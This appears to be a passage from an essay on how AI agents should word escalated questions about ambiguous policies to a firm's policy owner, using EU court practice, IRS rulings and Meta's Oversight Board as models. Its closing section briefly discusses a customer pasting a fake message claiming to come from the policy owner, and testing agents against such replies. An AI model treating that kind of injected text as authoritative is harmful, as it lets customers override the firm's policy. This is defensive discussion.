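This is close to what a firm might want, but it shows how easily a decision about one case can become a general policy. The organiser may have been thinking only of this professor. In another example, the organiser prefers the professor to come in person because the audience may be large. Long and colleagues describe how the system turns this preference into a policy that remote talks are not preferred. If the stored policy leaves out the reason, the system may discourage a student from giving a remote talk to a dozen people. The organiser can see and edit the policies, but has to notice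 the problem first.

Ten people used the system in simulations on two consecutive days. Their average rating of how well its policies and email templates matched their values rose from 5.50 out of 7 after the first session to 6.12 after the second. Two organisers then used it for three real events. These results suggest that people find stored answers useful. But the study had no comparison group without stored answers, and Long and colleagues did not separately count how often a stored rule produced the right decision in a later case. Participants also remained reluctant to let the system send clarification emails to speakers without checking them.

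### Testing a lesson before using it

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the bank BMO, where an agent checks the financial documents that people submit with mortgage applications. When the agent makes a mistake, an expert usually marks the case and gives the correct output, but doesn't state the general rule behind it. ESCROW turns this feedback into a test case with a description of what went wrong. It then proposes changes to the agent's written procedures and tests them on current cases and a sample of old ones.

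For example, the agent calculated an employee's base pay from the hourly rate and the hours worked, when it should have copied the figure on the payslip. The resulting test case checks whether a revised procedure fixes this. ESCROW rejects a revision if performance in any of three categories of case falls by more than 5 per cent of its starting level. In one run, it rejected four of nine revisions because gains in one category had hidden losses in another. A check like this would have helped with the insurance note in PolicyBank.

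On 210 new cases, the agent got 23.3 per cent right with procedures that a language model had written from the bank's policies. It got 60.0 per cent right after experts edited the procedures, and 80.0 per cent with ESCROW's revisions. A case counted as right if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts, so the scoring was more lenient than PolicyBank's. The experts' edits are probably the closest match in these studies to general clarifications written by real policy owners. On unusual cases that the policy didn't explicitly cover, these edits raised the score from zero to 42.9 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for ESCROW.

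Later lessons can also undo earlier ones. Shu and colleagues revised the procedures four times, using feedback from successive 15-day periods. The agent's score on past cases fell from 85.7 to 70.0 per cent without a store of solved cases to test against, but stayed near 84 per cent with one.

ESCROW can't test general advice that comes without a case. About 3 per cent of the feedback was of this kind, and the system attached it to the relevant procedure as a note. A policy owner's statement that one test run doesn't count as use might also become a note, unless it came with the coffee machine case and the expected result. The agent already has the case, so it could supply these details when it stores the answer.

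### No policy owner has taken the test

None of these studies has an agent ask a firm's policy owner about an unclear clause and then tracks how the answer affects later cases. DoubleAgents comes closest, but the organisers who used it answered questions about their own preferences and could review what the agent did next. Choi and colleagues wrote the clarifications themselves, after seeing the expected answers.

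A real owner has to decide what the answer should be. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), experts rated an AI system higher for finding gaps in security policies than for recommending changes. The paper explains that the right change may depend on legal requirements, existing responsibilities or how much risk the organisation accepts, which the policy documents may not mention.

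An owner might also answer in a hurry, contradict a colleague or change the policy a month later. The experiments provide little evidence on how an agent would handle this. In PolicyBank, the feedback always reflected the answer key, and the next similar case came immediately. An agent in a firm might wait weeks for another customer with a once-used coffee machine, and by then it could have stored hundreds of other answers.

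## Should a policy owner answer the general question or decide the case?

When an agent asks whether one test run counts as use, the policy owner may reply with either a general clarification ("running an appliance once, to check that it works, is not use") or a case decision ("refund this customer"). The Court of Justice, by contrast, is officially limited to interpreting the rule.

Lawyers have long argued about how specific the Court's answers should be. Krommendijk found that the Court went beyond pure interpretation in more than half of the judgments he studied. He lists four advantages and four risks of tailoring judgments to the case, and thinks the Court should generally stay closer to interpretation. Some of his reasons apply more strongly to firms than to courts, while others hardly apply to firms.

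### Reasons to decide the case

A specific answer is useful straight away, and most of the national judges Krommendijk interviewed preferred one. An agent told to refund a customer can hardly misread the instruction. But the instruction doesn't help with the next customer. This matters more for an agent, which may see a similar dispute the same afternoon, than for a national judge, who may not see one for years.

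Specific answers can also create certainty. In *FNV*, a Dutch trade union argued that lorry drivers from Eastern Europe were entitled to Dutch rates of pay. The Court replied that this depended on whether their work had a sufficiently close connection with the Netherlands, and listed factors for judges to weigh. Commentators complained that this was too vague to show what the ruling meant in practice.

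But the problem with *FNV* was its vagueness, and a general rule can be precise. Courts hesitate to set exact limits, which is why the six-month minimum in *Grundig Italiana* surprised people. A policy owner doesn't have that difficulty and can say that customers may test an appliance twice.

Krommendijk's third argument is uniformity. National courts refer customs questions partly to get one classification for the whole Union, so that, as a Dutch judge told him, "the whole of Europe knows where we stand". If one country charged a higher duty than its neighbour on the same product, importers could bring it in through the neighbour.

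This is a good reason to be specific about a product, but a ruling on a product covers every shipment of it. The equivalent in a firm would be a clarification about one model of coffee machine. Decisions about individual customers are uniform only if the policy owner remembers the earlier ones and follows them.

Finally, a specific answer is harder for courts or governments to evade if they don't want to apply the rule. In *IS*, a Hungarian judge faced disciplinary proceedings after making a reference, and Hungary's supreme court had the power to declare such a reference unlawful. The answer was fairly obvious from earlier rulings, but the Court of Justice still spelled out what those rulings meant for Hungary.

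An AI agent may lean persistently in one direction, even though it has no government to protect. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, leaned in opposite directions in the airline test that Cao examined. If a clarification leaves room for judgement, the two models may apply it differently. The policy owner could prevent this by deciding every case, but writing a more precise rule and occasionally checking the results would take less time.

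### Nightdresses

The best-known argument against detailed answers comes from a dispute about nightwear. In 1985, a company called Wiener imported lightweight knitted garments from Thailand and declared them as nightdresses. German customs officers later classified them as dresses, which carried a higher duty. The garments were loose and reached the knee or thigh, and some had belts. Independent specialists thought they were wholly or mainly for wearing in bed. A German finance court ruled against Wiener because it believed a nightdress had to be for bed only, and it thought people might also wear these garments as leisure wear.

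Germany's Federal Finance Court was inclined to agree, but the Court of Justice had recently held that "pyjamas" included garments that people wear mainly in bed. The German judges asked whether the same was true of nightdresses.

In his opinion in *Wiener S.I. GmbH v Hauptzollamt Emmerich*, Jacobs (1997) asked whether the Court should be answering questions like this at all. He did not want it to give purely abstract answers, and thought it was right in principle to fit each answer to the needs of the referring court. But he thought this would attract "a virtually infinite number of questions", because lawyers can present any application of a rule as a question about its interpretation and can always point out that the facts differ from those of the last case. Later in the opinion, in a passage Bobek quotes, he warned that detailed answers "may merely provoke further questions".

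The case note *Wiener SI GmbH v Hauptzollamt Emmerich* quotes his view that the Court's existing rulings gave national courts enough guidance "to decide many cases for themselves". Another Advocate General, Sharpston, later made a similar complaint that "ingenious lawyers can always find a reason" to treat a client's situation as different.

The history of the nightdress rules gives this argument some support. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Wiener S.I. GmbH v Hauptzollamt Emmerich* (1997) mentions two regulations that the European Commission adopted in 1989. In February, the Commission decided that a lightweight garment with a tie string at the waist was a dress. Three weeks later, it ruled in another regulation that similar garments without a tie string weren't nightdresses either.

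But vague answers also lead to more questions. The series of airline cases that Bobek criticised began with a general definition of "extraordinary circumstances", and British judges asked again about Sunday trading because the first ruling gave too little guidance. These examples don't show whether detail or vagueness causes more repeat questions, but they suggest that an answer is most likely to prevent further questions if it gives a reason people can apply to new facts.

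An agent in a firm has no ingenious lawyer, and the experiments so far suggest that agents ask too rarely. The danger comes from the number of cases. If the owner only decides individual cases, an agent that treats each decision as limited to its case must ask again whenever the question comes up.

### Mistakes, contradictions and workload

Krommendijk also warns that the Court may get the facts or the national law wrong. In a Dutch case about a tenant who had sublet social housing, the Court assumed that the claim to the tenant's profits was based on the Dutch Civil Code. The Amsterdam judges had to point out that a term of the contract also supported the claim. This was the only judgment in his sample that caused serious trouble of this kind, though he could check what happened afterwards only in the Dutch and Irish cases.

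Very specific rulings can also leave people outside the case less certain about the law. A principle is hard to extract from a ruling that depends on many facts, and two such rulings may seem to contradict each other. Van Vliet, a former judge of the Dutch Supreme Court, complained that the Court's tax rulings lacked a clear line because it so often acted as a judge of the facts. Krommendijk calls it a paradox that specificity can both increase and reduce certainty. Specificity probably does both because the parties gain certainty while everyone else may lose it.

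His fourth concern is workload. The legal scholars Weiler and Jacqué wrote in 1990 that deciding tariff cases was a "very wasteful and inefficient" use of the Court's time. One proposed solution was a separate customs court, and the General Court now handles these cases. A firm could similarly let experienced support staff decide unusual cases while the policy owner writes the rules, but it would need to make sure the staff didn't gradually create a policy of their own.

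### How is a firm different?

The strongest legal objection to deciding the case is that the Court of Justice must respect the role the treaty gives the national judge. This objection does not apply in a firm, because an AI agent has no role of its own that the policy owner must respect.

However, the agent's lack of independence removes a safeguard. Mr Justice Laddie could refuse to accept the Court of Justice's view of the facts about Arsenal's scarves. An agent told to "refund this customer" may do so even if the warehouse has since reported that the item was used for two weeks. The owner should tell the agent to come back if the facts turn out to be different.

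A policy owner can also read the agent's records, including the order history and the conversation with the customer, whereas the Court of Justice depends largely on what a national judge writes in about ten pages. Reading the records makes mistakes of fact less likely, but it takes time, and some of the evidence may not have arrived yet.

The owner can change the rule as well as interpret it, but a customer who bought a machine under the old wording may reasonably expect the firm to honour that wording. In *Wiener*, the Court of Justice refused to use the 1989 regulations to interpret the rules that had applied when the garments arrived in 1985. An owner who changes a policy should say so and give a starting date, so that the agent can apply the old version to earlier purchases.

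The number of cases an answer affects probably matters most. If the owner mistakenly approves one €80 refund, the firm loses €80, but if the same mistake is in a clarification that the agent applies to 3,000 returns, the firm loses €240,000. A general answer therefore deserves more care. But a case decision can do the same damage if the agent stores it as a rule, as DoubleAgents did after an organiser allowed one professor to speak by video.

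Deciding individual cases can also be less fair, because the owner can see who the customer is and how angrily they have complained. Stating a rule that will also apply to other people makes it harder to favour the loudest customer, even unintentionally.

### The US tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives general and individual answers in separate kinds of rulings. In a revenue ruling, the IRS publishes its conclusion about how the law applies to a specific set of facts. For instance, it may hold that taxpayers can deduct certain car expenses. In a private letter ruling, it tells one taxpayer how the law applies to their own transaction, usually before it takes place.

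A private letter ruling binds the IRS only if the taxpayer described the transaction fully and accurately and then carried it out as described. Neither other taxpayers nor IRS staff can rely on the ruling as a precedent. A policy owner could also make a decision conditional on the facts, by writing, "Refund this customer, provided that the machine was run only once".

A third document, the technical advice memorandum, most closely resembles an answer to an agent's question. An IRS office examining a tax return or refund claim can ask the agency's lawyers about a technical point. Their answer is the IRS's final position on that point, but only in that case. The procedure therefore resembles a preliminary reference, except that the answer has no general force.

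A policy owner can still turn an individual answer into a general one. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) explains that some revenue rulings are based on earlier rulings to taxpayers or advice to field offices. Before publishing them, the IRS removes details that could identify anyone. The published version applies the law to the "pivotal facts" and may serve as a precedent, but IRS staff may not cite unpublished rulings in other cases.

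According to a Society of Actuaries newsletter (2016), asking the IRS for published guidance is "neither certain nor fast" and makes most sense for issues that affect a whole industry, while a private letter ruling is better for taxpayers who need a relatively quick answer or one that fits their own circumstances. The IRS also puts quicker general information on its website, but its *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance* warns that this information may leave out special rules or exceptions. A policy owner who writes a clarification in two minutes may leave them out too.

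### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta still writes the rules, so the Board isn't a policy owner, but it also answers questions in two forms. It issues case decisions on whether particular posts should stay up, and policy advisory opinions on broader questions from Meta.

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a case decision binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, and Meta has seven days to comply. Meta must also look for "identical content with parallel context" and act on any it finds if it has the technical and operational capacity. This extends a decision to near-copies of the post without turning it into a rule for all similar posts. Advisory opinions don't bind Meta, though it must respond publicly within 60 days.

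| Answer | What it covers | Effect on that matter | Effect on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS revenue ruling | The law applied to stated facts | States the IRS's conclusion | May serve as a precedent |
| IRS private letter ruling | One taxpayer's transaction | Binds the IRS if the facts are as described | Not a precedent |
| IRS technical advice memorandum | One issue in a pending case | Final IRS position | Limited to that case |
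| Oversight Board case decision | Particular posts | Binds Meta | Meta must look for near-copies |
| Oversight Board advisory opinion | A policy question from Meta | Does not bind Meta | Meta must consider it and respond |

Meta recently wanted to expand Community Notes, a system in which users fact-check posts, beyond the United States. It asked the Oversight Board for an advisory opinion on which factors to consider when deciding which countries to leave out. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* identified risks in countries with repressive governments, certain elections, or a continuing crisis or conflict. Meta still had to apply these factors to each country.

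Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* reports that Meta asked for the opinion in November 2025 and the Board published it in March 2026. That is not obviously slower than a case decision, since the Board can take 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. But the opinion took a lot of work, running to 15,000 words according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO* that it is implementing the first recommendation only "in part".

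The Oversight Board often includes general advice in its case decisions. In September 2026, it told Meta to take down deepfakes of a councillor in Scotland and a Muslim campaigner, and added nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) gives hate speech against refugees as a reason for removing the councillor's video.

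In these decisions, the order to remove the videos binds Meta, but the recommendations do not. Under the EU procedure, the interpretation binds the referring court, which then decides the outcome. A policy owner can make both parts of an answer binding, but should tell the agent which parts are rules. Otherwise, the agent might mistake a passing comment for policy or disregard a new policy.

### When does a general answer save time?

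The answer depends on how often the question comes up and how often the agent misapplies the rule. The figures in this example are invented for illustration and don't come from any study. Suppose a general answer takes the policy owner 60 minutes and a case decision takes 10. Each time the agent misapplies the general answer, somebody spends 40 minutes repairing the mistake. For *n* cases and an error rate of *e*, the costs in minutes are:

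*general answer: 60 + 40 × e × n*

*case decisions: 10 × n*

At an error rate of 5 per cent, repairs add an average of two minutes per case. After seven cases, the general answer has taken 74 minutes in total, compared with 70 for deciding each case. After eight, it has taken less time, at 76 minutes compared with 80. At an error rate of 25 per cent, repairs take an average of ten minutes per case, as long as a case decision, so the owner never recovers the initial hour.

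| Error rate | General answer becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| 5% | From the 8th case |
| 10% | From the 11th case |
| 20% | From the 31st case |
| 25% | Never |

With 1,000 cases and an error rate of 5 per cent, answering the general question would take about 34 hours in total, compared with 167 hours for deciding each case. The total depends heavily on the error rate, so spending another half hour on a clearer rule could easily be worthwhile. In the PolicyBank experiment, the agent failed in about 10 per cent of single attempts on the airline tasks even with the gold-standard clarification. If every failure had been a misapplication, the break-even point in the table would be the 11th case.

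The calculation assumes that somebody notices every mistake, including undeserved refunds, that the owner's case decisions are always right, and that the general rule is sound. It also leaves out the time customers spend waiting. If the owner decides each case, every customer has to wait for the owner, whereas a general answer delays only those whose cases arrive before it is ready.

Mistakes may also come in groups. An agent that wrongly thinks the rule excludes blenders will probably get every blender case wrong, so one correction could fix them all. That makes repairs easier if somebody spots the pattern early, but harder if nobody does for months.

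Finally, the owner doesn't know how many similar cases will arrive. The owner can decide the first case individually and write a rule when the question comes up again, much as the IRS bases some revenue rulings on earlier private rulings. Until then, the agent should store the decision with a note that it applies only to that case.

### Giving the rule and the result together

The owner doesn't always have to choose. A combined answer states a rule and then says what follows from it on the facts the agent has described. For the coffee machine, the owner might write:

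- **Rule:** Running an appliance once, to check that it works, is not use.
- **Result:** If this customer ran the machine only once, for that purpose, the "unused condition" clause allows the return.

The agent can handle this case immediately and has a rule for the next one. The result also shows how the owner expects the rule to work, so the firm can use it as a test case when changing the agent's instructions. A revenue ruling has much the same structure, since it applies the law to stated facts and officials can reuse it.

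The word "if" in the result matters. In *Wiener*, the Court of Justice defined a nightdress as a garment intended to be worn "exclusively or essentially in bed". In one paragraph, it said that Wiener's goods were intended essentially for bed and so had to count as nightdresses. Six paragraphs later, it told the German judges to decide whether the goods had those characteristics, taking into account their cut and changes in fashion. A reader could reasonably wonder whether the Court had decided the point. It would have been clearer to say that the goods were nightdresses if the German judges found that people would wear them mainly in bed.

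A combined answer can still mislead an agent about which facts matter. After reading an answer about a coffee machine, the agent might refuse to apply the rule to a blender, or might decide that any brief use is acceptable. The owner can reduce this risk by naming the important facts and adding a case with the opposite outcome, such as a machine that someone used for a weekend.

When a question is likely to recur and the relevant facts are known, the best default seems to be an answer that both states the rule and decides the case. Krommendijk quotes Tridimas's view that the Court's default should be "guidance rather than outcome", but that view partly reflects the division of powers between courts, and a policy owner has no similar reason to withhold the result. This recommendation is based on argument, because none of the experiments with AI agents compared a combined answer with the same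 rule on its own.

Answering only the general question is better when important facts are still missing, or when knowing who the customer is might sway the owner. It also makes sense when many cases are waiting and none is typical.

Deciding only the case makes sense for a freak accident, an emergency that leaves no time to think about a rule, or a deliberate exception. If a customer missed the return deadline because she was in hospital, the owner may want to refund her as an exception, without promising the same to everyone who returns something late. The owner should then tell the agent that the refund is a gesture of goodwill and not an interpretation of the deadline.

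## How should an AI agent word the question it escalates?

A policy owner can state a rule and apply it in the same reply only if the agent has asked about the rule and described the case. Such a question is hard to write. Long and colleagues think that the people who tried their seminar system kept checking its clarification emails because writing one requires the agent to spot an ambiguity, work out what information is missing and find the right question.

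The method below draws mainly on court practice. Experiments with AI agents support a few parts of it, but nobody has tested the whole method by having agents send complete questions to a real policy owner and measuring how useful the answers are.

Szpunar's model request for national judges is a good place to start. In his invented case, a consumer paid for goods online and received nothing, and national law requires mediation before the consumer can sue. The judge asks whether an EU directive rules out compulsory mediation in disputes about undelivered goods. The question leaves out the product and the dates, which appear earlier in the request. In a separate part, the judge explains why deciding the claim requires an answer.

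### The parts of the question

An escalated question can follow a similar plan. "Court practice" in the table means that national judges already do this or that the Court of Justice asks them to.

| Part | What the agent writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The exact clause, with its version and date | Court practice, and an experiment on a related point |
| Question | "Must this term be read as covering situations of this kind?" | Court practice, and an experiment on a related point |
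| Facts | Established, assumed and disputed facts, listed separately | Inferred from court practice |
| Readings | The plausible meanings of the term | Bobek's proposal |
| Consequences | The result under each reading, for this case and two similar ones | Inferred |
| Provisional answer | The reading the agent would choose, with reasons | Court practice, and counts of how often the Court agreed |
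| Frequency | How often the question comes up | Inferred from Bobek's proposal |
| Meanwhile | What the agent will do until the owner replies | Inferred from court practice |

An agent should give the exact title and date of the rule it is asking about, as far as possible, because the owner may have changed the policy since the customer's purchase. Düsterhaus (2025), in *Preliminary ruling references*, tells judges to do the same for the laws they cite. Small differences in wording also matter. Borkakoty and colleagues quote one Amazon clause that requires "unused condition" and paraphrase another that requires "original or unused condition". A coffee machine that someone has run once and cleaned might still be in its original condition even if it is no longer unused.

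Having the rule's text also helps an agent decide whether to ask at all. Long and colleagues tested whether a model could tell which of 100 situations went beyond the existing policies. It was right 79 per cent of the time without examples or the policies, 88 per cent with examples alone, and 93 per cent with both. They did not test whether quoting the text helps the person who answers.

The suggested wording for the question comes from the Court's formula, in which a provision "must be interpreted as meaning" something. With this wording, the agent asks what a term means rather than what it should do.

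Borkakoty and colleagues provide some evidence for this choice. They ran 80 of their return scenarios in three ways: with the ambiguous policy, with a clarification added to the policy, and with a fixed instruction for how to resolve the case. An AI judge rated the conversations and outcomes. The clarification raised the average rating on every measure, and the fixed instruction scored lower than the clarification on all of them. The team attributes the lower scores to the instruction forcing agents into outcomes that contradicted their own reasoning. The ratings are a reason to ask what a policy means, though they don't show that the outcomes were what the firm would have wanted.

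The right wording also depends on the kind of ambiguity. "Unused" is vague because it has borderline cases, so the agent should ask whether a type of case counts as unused. Under another clause in the same study, customers should not put items from different orders in one return, but the clause gives no consequence, so the agent should ask what happens if a customer does. A third clause requires intact hygiene seals, attached tags and the original packaging, but doesn't make clear whether one missing tag rules out a refund or only reduces it.

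When one request raises several questions, the agent should number them. A customer in the study wanted to return headphones tested for about two hours, a wall adapter used once and an unopened laptop cover, and had just received a warning about abusing the returns service. This raised two separate questions, what counts as use and what counts as abuse, and a single "yes" in reply to both would be hard to interpret.

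The agent should sort the facts in its question into established, assumed and disputed. A fact is established if a reliable record shows it or everyone agrees on it, assumed if the agent is relying on it without having checked it, and disputed if people disagree about it. Sorting the facts this way shows the owner which conditions to attach to the result.

The agent should keep its conclusions out of this list. In *Alchaster*, the Irish judges' eight considerations included the fact that the United Kingdom belonged to the European Convention on Human Rights, their own conclusion that nobody had established a real risk of a breach, and a note about what nobody had argued. All of this was useful to the Court, but a policy owner reading a similar list in a hurry could mistake the agent's opinion for a fact.

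Bobek wanted national judges to move from "I do not know" to "these are the alternatives I have to choose from". The alternative readings could come from the parties, earlier judgments or the judge. He thought the need to refer was especially clear when courts had already adopted different readings in final decisions. Disagreement across cases suggests a deeper problem than disagreement between two courts within a single case, where one of them may simply have made a mistake.

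An agent can look for the same pattern in the firm's records. If staff have refunded some customers after a test run and refused others, the rule is probably ambiguous. Bobek didn't expect judges to search the case law of every member state, because few have the time, but an agent with access to past returns has less reason to skip the search. The agent should still leave the list of readings open, since the owner may prefer one it hasn't thought of.

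The agent should state the consequences of each reading for the present case and two others. The readings should give different results for one of the two, so that the owner can see how the choice affects cases beyond the present one. The other should fall outside the rule on every reading, to mark a limit. The sister tasks in the PolicyBank experiment had no such limit.

The reasons an agent gives for its provisional answer are more useful than the answer itself. In Petrić's sample, judges whose answers the Court rejected had nearly always missed most of the Court's arguments. An owner can therefore check for what is missing from the agent's reasoning before looking at its conclusion.

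The agent should say how many similar cases there are, so that the owner can judge how much care the answer deserves. It should also say when it needs a reply and what it will do while it waits, such as collecting photographs. If a deadline is close, it should explain what it will do if nobody answers in time. Other things being equal, this should be something the firm can undo, such as delaying a refund, because a refund is easier to pay late than to recover.

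### Three checks before sending

1. Drop every fact whose change would not change the answer.
2. Ask whether the question will recur.
3. Write down the outcome under each possible answer.

Dropping irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the coffee machine and the day of purchase, makes the question more general. *Achmea*, another example in Szpunar's guide, shows that a general question can still contain a rather specific fact. The referring court asked whether EU law ruled out clauses that let investors take a member state to arbitration under a treaty between two member states. The question didn't name the investor or either state, but it mentioned that the states had made the treaty before one of them joined the EU, a fact that might have affected the answer.

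An agent can check a fact only against the readings it has thought of, and a detail that makes no difference under those may matter under another. So the agent should remove the detail from the question but give the owner a link to the full record.

An agent can often answer Bobek's recurrence check by counting cases. It should drop the irrelevant facts before it counts. If it finds only one such case in three years, it can say so and ask for a case decision. The CJEU similarly advises judges that a reference is particularly useful when a new question is of general importance for the uniform application of EU law, or when existing rulings don't seem to clarify a new situation.

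Writing down the result of each possible answer catches two faults. If every answer leads to the same result, the agent doesn't need to ask in order to decide this case. If the agent can't fill in a result even after assuming that its account of the facts is correct, the question is too abstract. Taking the first check too far causes this second fault, because an agent that keeps deleting details will eventually be left with "What does 'unused' mean?"

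No experiment has tested whether agents that run these checks ask better questions.

### The coffee machine, from question to refund

The agent could ask the owner about the customer's test run in at least three ways:

| Version | Question | Possible reply | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too specific | May the customer who bought a red coffee machine on Tuesday and ran it once have a refund? | "Yes." | Pay this customer, without knowing which fact mattered |
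| Too abstract | What does "unused" mean? | "Fit to sell as new." | Very little, until someone decides whether the shop could sell this machine as new |
| Usable | Must "unused condition" be read as covering an appliance that a customer has run once, only to check that it works? | "Yes" or "no", with a reason | Decide this case once it has confirmed the facts, and others like it |

The full message might look like this. The dates and counts are invented.

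- **Rule:** "Items can be returned as long as they are in unused condition." This is from the returns policy of 1 October, which applied when the customer ordered.
- **Question:** Must "unused condition" be read as covering an appliance that a customer has run once, only to check that it works?
- **Established:** The customer ran the machine.
- **Assumed:** She ran it only once, to check that it works. This is her account, and the warehouse hasn't inspected the machine.
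- **Disputed:** Nothing so far.
- **Reading A:** A single test run is not use.
- **Reading B:** Any run is use.
- **Provisional answer:** Reading A, because a customer can't find out whether a machine works without running it. The best argument for reading B is that the clause contains no exception for testing.
- **Frequency:** There were 14 similar requests in the past three months. Nine customers got a refund and five did not.
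- **Meanwhile:** The return stays open while the agent asks for photographs. The customer expects a decision by Friday.

The agent adds the consequences in a small table:

| Case | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| This coffee machine | Clause allows the return, if the assumed facts are right | Clause does not allow it |
| A blender run once, to check that it works | Clause allows the return | Clause does not allow it |
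| A coffee machine used for a weekend | Clause does not allow it | Clause does not allow it |

The owner reads this and decides that the agent has asked a slightly wrong question. The firm wants to resell returned appliances as new. Running a little water through a coffee machine does no harm, but the firm won't sell a machine as new once somebody has made coffee in it. The owner therefore rewords the question to ask what may pass through an appliance during a test, and replies:

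- **Rule:** An appliance for making food or drink is still unused after one test run if only water has gone through it. If any other food or drink has gone through it, it is used.
- **Result:** If this customer ran the machine once, with water only, the clause allows the return.
- **Limit:** This answer doesn't cover other kinds of product.

The owner has chosen neither of the agent's readings. The new rule is narrower than the question, since it doesn't cover power drills. It also depends on whether the customer used water or coffee, a fact that the agent left out and that made no difference under reading A or reading B.

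So the agent must repeat the check on outcomes, this time with the owner's actual reply. It can't fill in the result yet because it doesn't know what went through the machine, so it asks the customer what she put in it. This is better than asking whether she used only water, which would reveal the answer that gets a refund. She replies that she ran one tank of water through it, as the manual recommends.

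The reply now settles whether the machine is unused, provided the warehouse finds no trace of coffee. The agent still has to check the rest of the policy, such as the deadline and any rule about packaging. If everything is in order, it accepts the return and pays the refund after the inspection.

If the customer hadn't remembered and the inspection had been inconclusive, the agent couldn't have decided the case from the owner's rule. It would have needed to send a new, general question about who gets the benefit of the doubt when the firm can't tell whether an appliance is unused, and to explain why the earlier reply didn't settle the case. The Milan judges whose second question went largely unanswered could not ask again so easily.

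A week later, another customer returns the same model. He also ran it once to check that it worked, but he made an espresso. The agent finds the owner's rule and tells him that the machine doesn't count as unused. Under Reading A, he would have received a refund. The agent doesn't need to ask the owner again, although it should check whether he qualifies under another clause, such as one for faulty machines.

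The agent can do this only if it finds the rule. Long and colleagues tested ways of finding the relevant policies in 30 situations from their seminar system, and scored them with the same combination of precision and recall that HiL-Bench uses. Searching with a short summary of the situation scored 0.70, while searching with details of the speakers, the time slots, or both scored no more than 0.27. For the espresso case, the agent might do better searching with "drink appliance, one test run, coffee" than with the whole conversation.

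### When the wording misleads the owner

A policy owner who is given a provisional answer may accept it or stay close to it without thinking the question through. Petrić's figures don't show whether this happens at the Court, and a busy policy owner may be easier to sway than a panel of judges.

The simplest remedy is to hide the agent's answer until the owner has written a first reply. The owner can then read the agent's reasons and revise the reply if they include something new. This takes a little time, so a firm might save it for questions that affect many customers.

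A firm can also measure anchoring, which researchers studying the Court cannot easily do. It could show the owner the provisional answer before the owner decides, for a random half of the questions. If the owner agreed with 80 per cent of the answers shown beforehand and 60 per cent of the hidden ones, the difference would suggest anchoring, given enough questions.

The agent's choice of facts can push the owner towards the answer the agent favours. An agent that favours a refund might write that the customer "briefly tested" the machine, while one that favours refusal might write that she "used it and changed her mind". Both descriptions could be true. In *Alchaster*, most of the considerations in the Irish judges' question pointed towards surrendering the man.

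For each reading, the agent should include the fact that best supports it. It should describe what people did without using the disputed term, for example by writing "ran the machine once" instead of "used" or "did not really use". Düsterhaus notes that judges may briefly set out the parties' main arguments if this helps the Court understand the case. An agent could give the customer's argument in a sentence. If the stakes justify it, a second agent could read the record and argue for the reading that the first agent rejected.

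The remaining risk is that the agent will apply the owner's reply to cases the owner never considered. When the seminar system asked about the professor's Zoom talk, it would have done better to ask whether any speaker who asks may appear by video, or only this one.

An agent can reduce this risk by storing the answer with the question, the reason, the stated limits and the policy version. Before it stores a rule, it can also tell the owner in one line how it plans to apply it: "This will cover blenders and kettles, but not headphones." The owner can correct this in a few seconds. The agent should ask again when a case differs in a way the reason doesn't address, such as a coffee machine that someone ran three times with water.

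### What OpenAI tells its models about asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers the risk that a model misunderstands its task. For example, a user might ask a model to clean up a desktop, and the model might delete all the files. To reduce this risk, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals", and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

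This is similar to the check on outcomes. The agent can safely assume a meaning for "unused" unless another meaning would change the customer's result, in which case it is worth asking.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in an earlier version, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI classed this rule as a guideline, the lowest-ranking kind of instruction in the *Model Spec*, which a developer or user can override implicitly. A firm that tells its agent to close every case in one conversation may therefore discourage it from asking questions, even unintentionally.

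These passages concern when to ask, not how to word the question. But OpenAI's ranking of instructions affects what the agent does with the owner's reply. Instructions from the developer, which would normally include a firm's returns policy, rank above those from the user, here the customer. The model should not let lower-ranking content influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. If a customer insists that "unused" only means undamaged, the agent can pass her argument on to the owner, but it shouldn't adopt that reading just because she insists.

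Under the *Model Spec*, messages that reach the model through a tool have no authority by default. If the policy owner answers through a ticketing system, for example, the model should treat the reply as information, not an instruction, unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it authority. So the firm should write in the agent's standing instructions that the owner's replies through that system count as policy. The default is useful when a customer pastes in a message supposedly from the policy owner. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow the document, so a firm would be wise to test its agent with both a real reply and a fake one.
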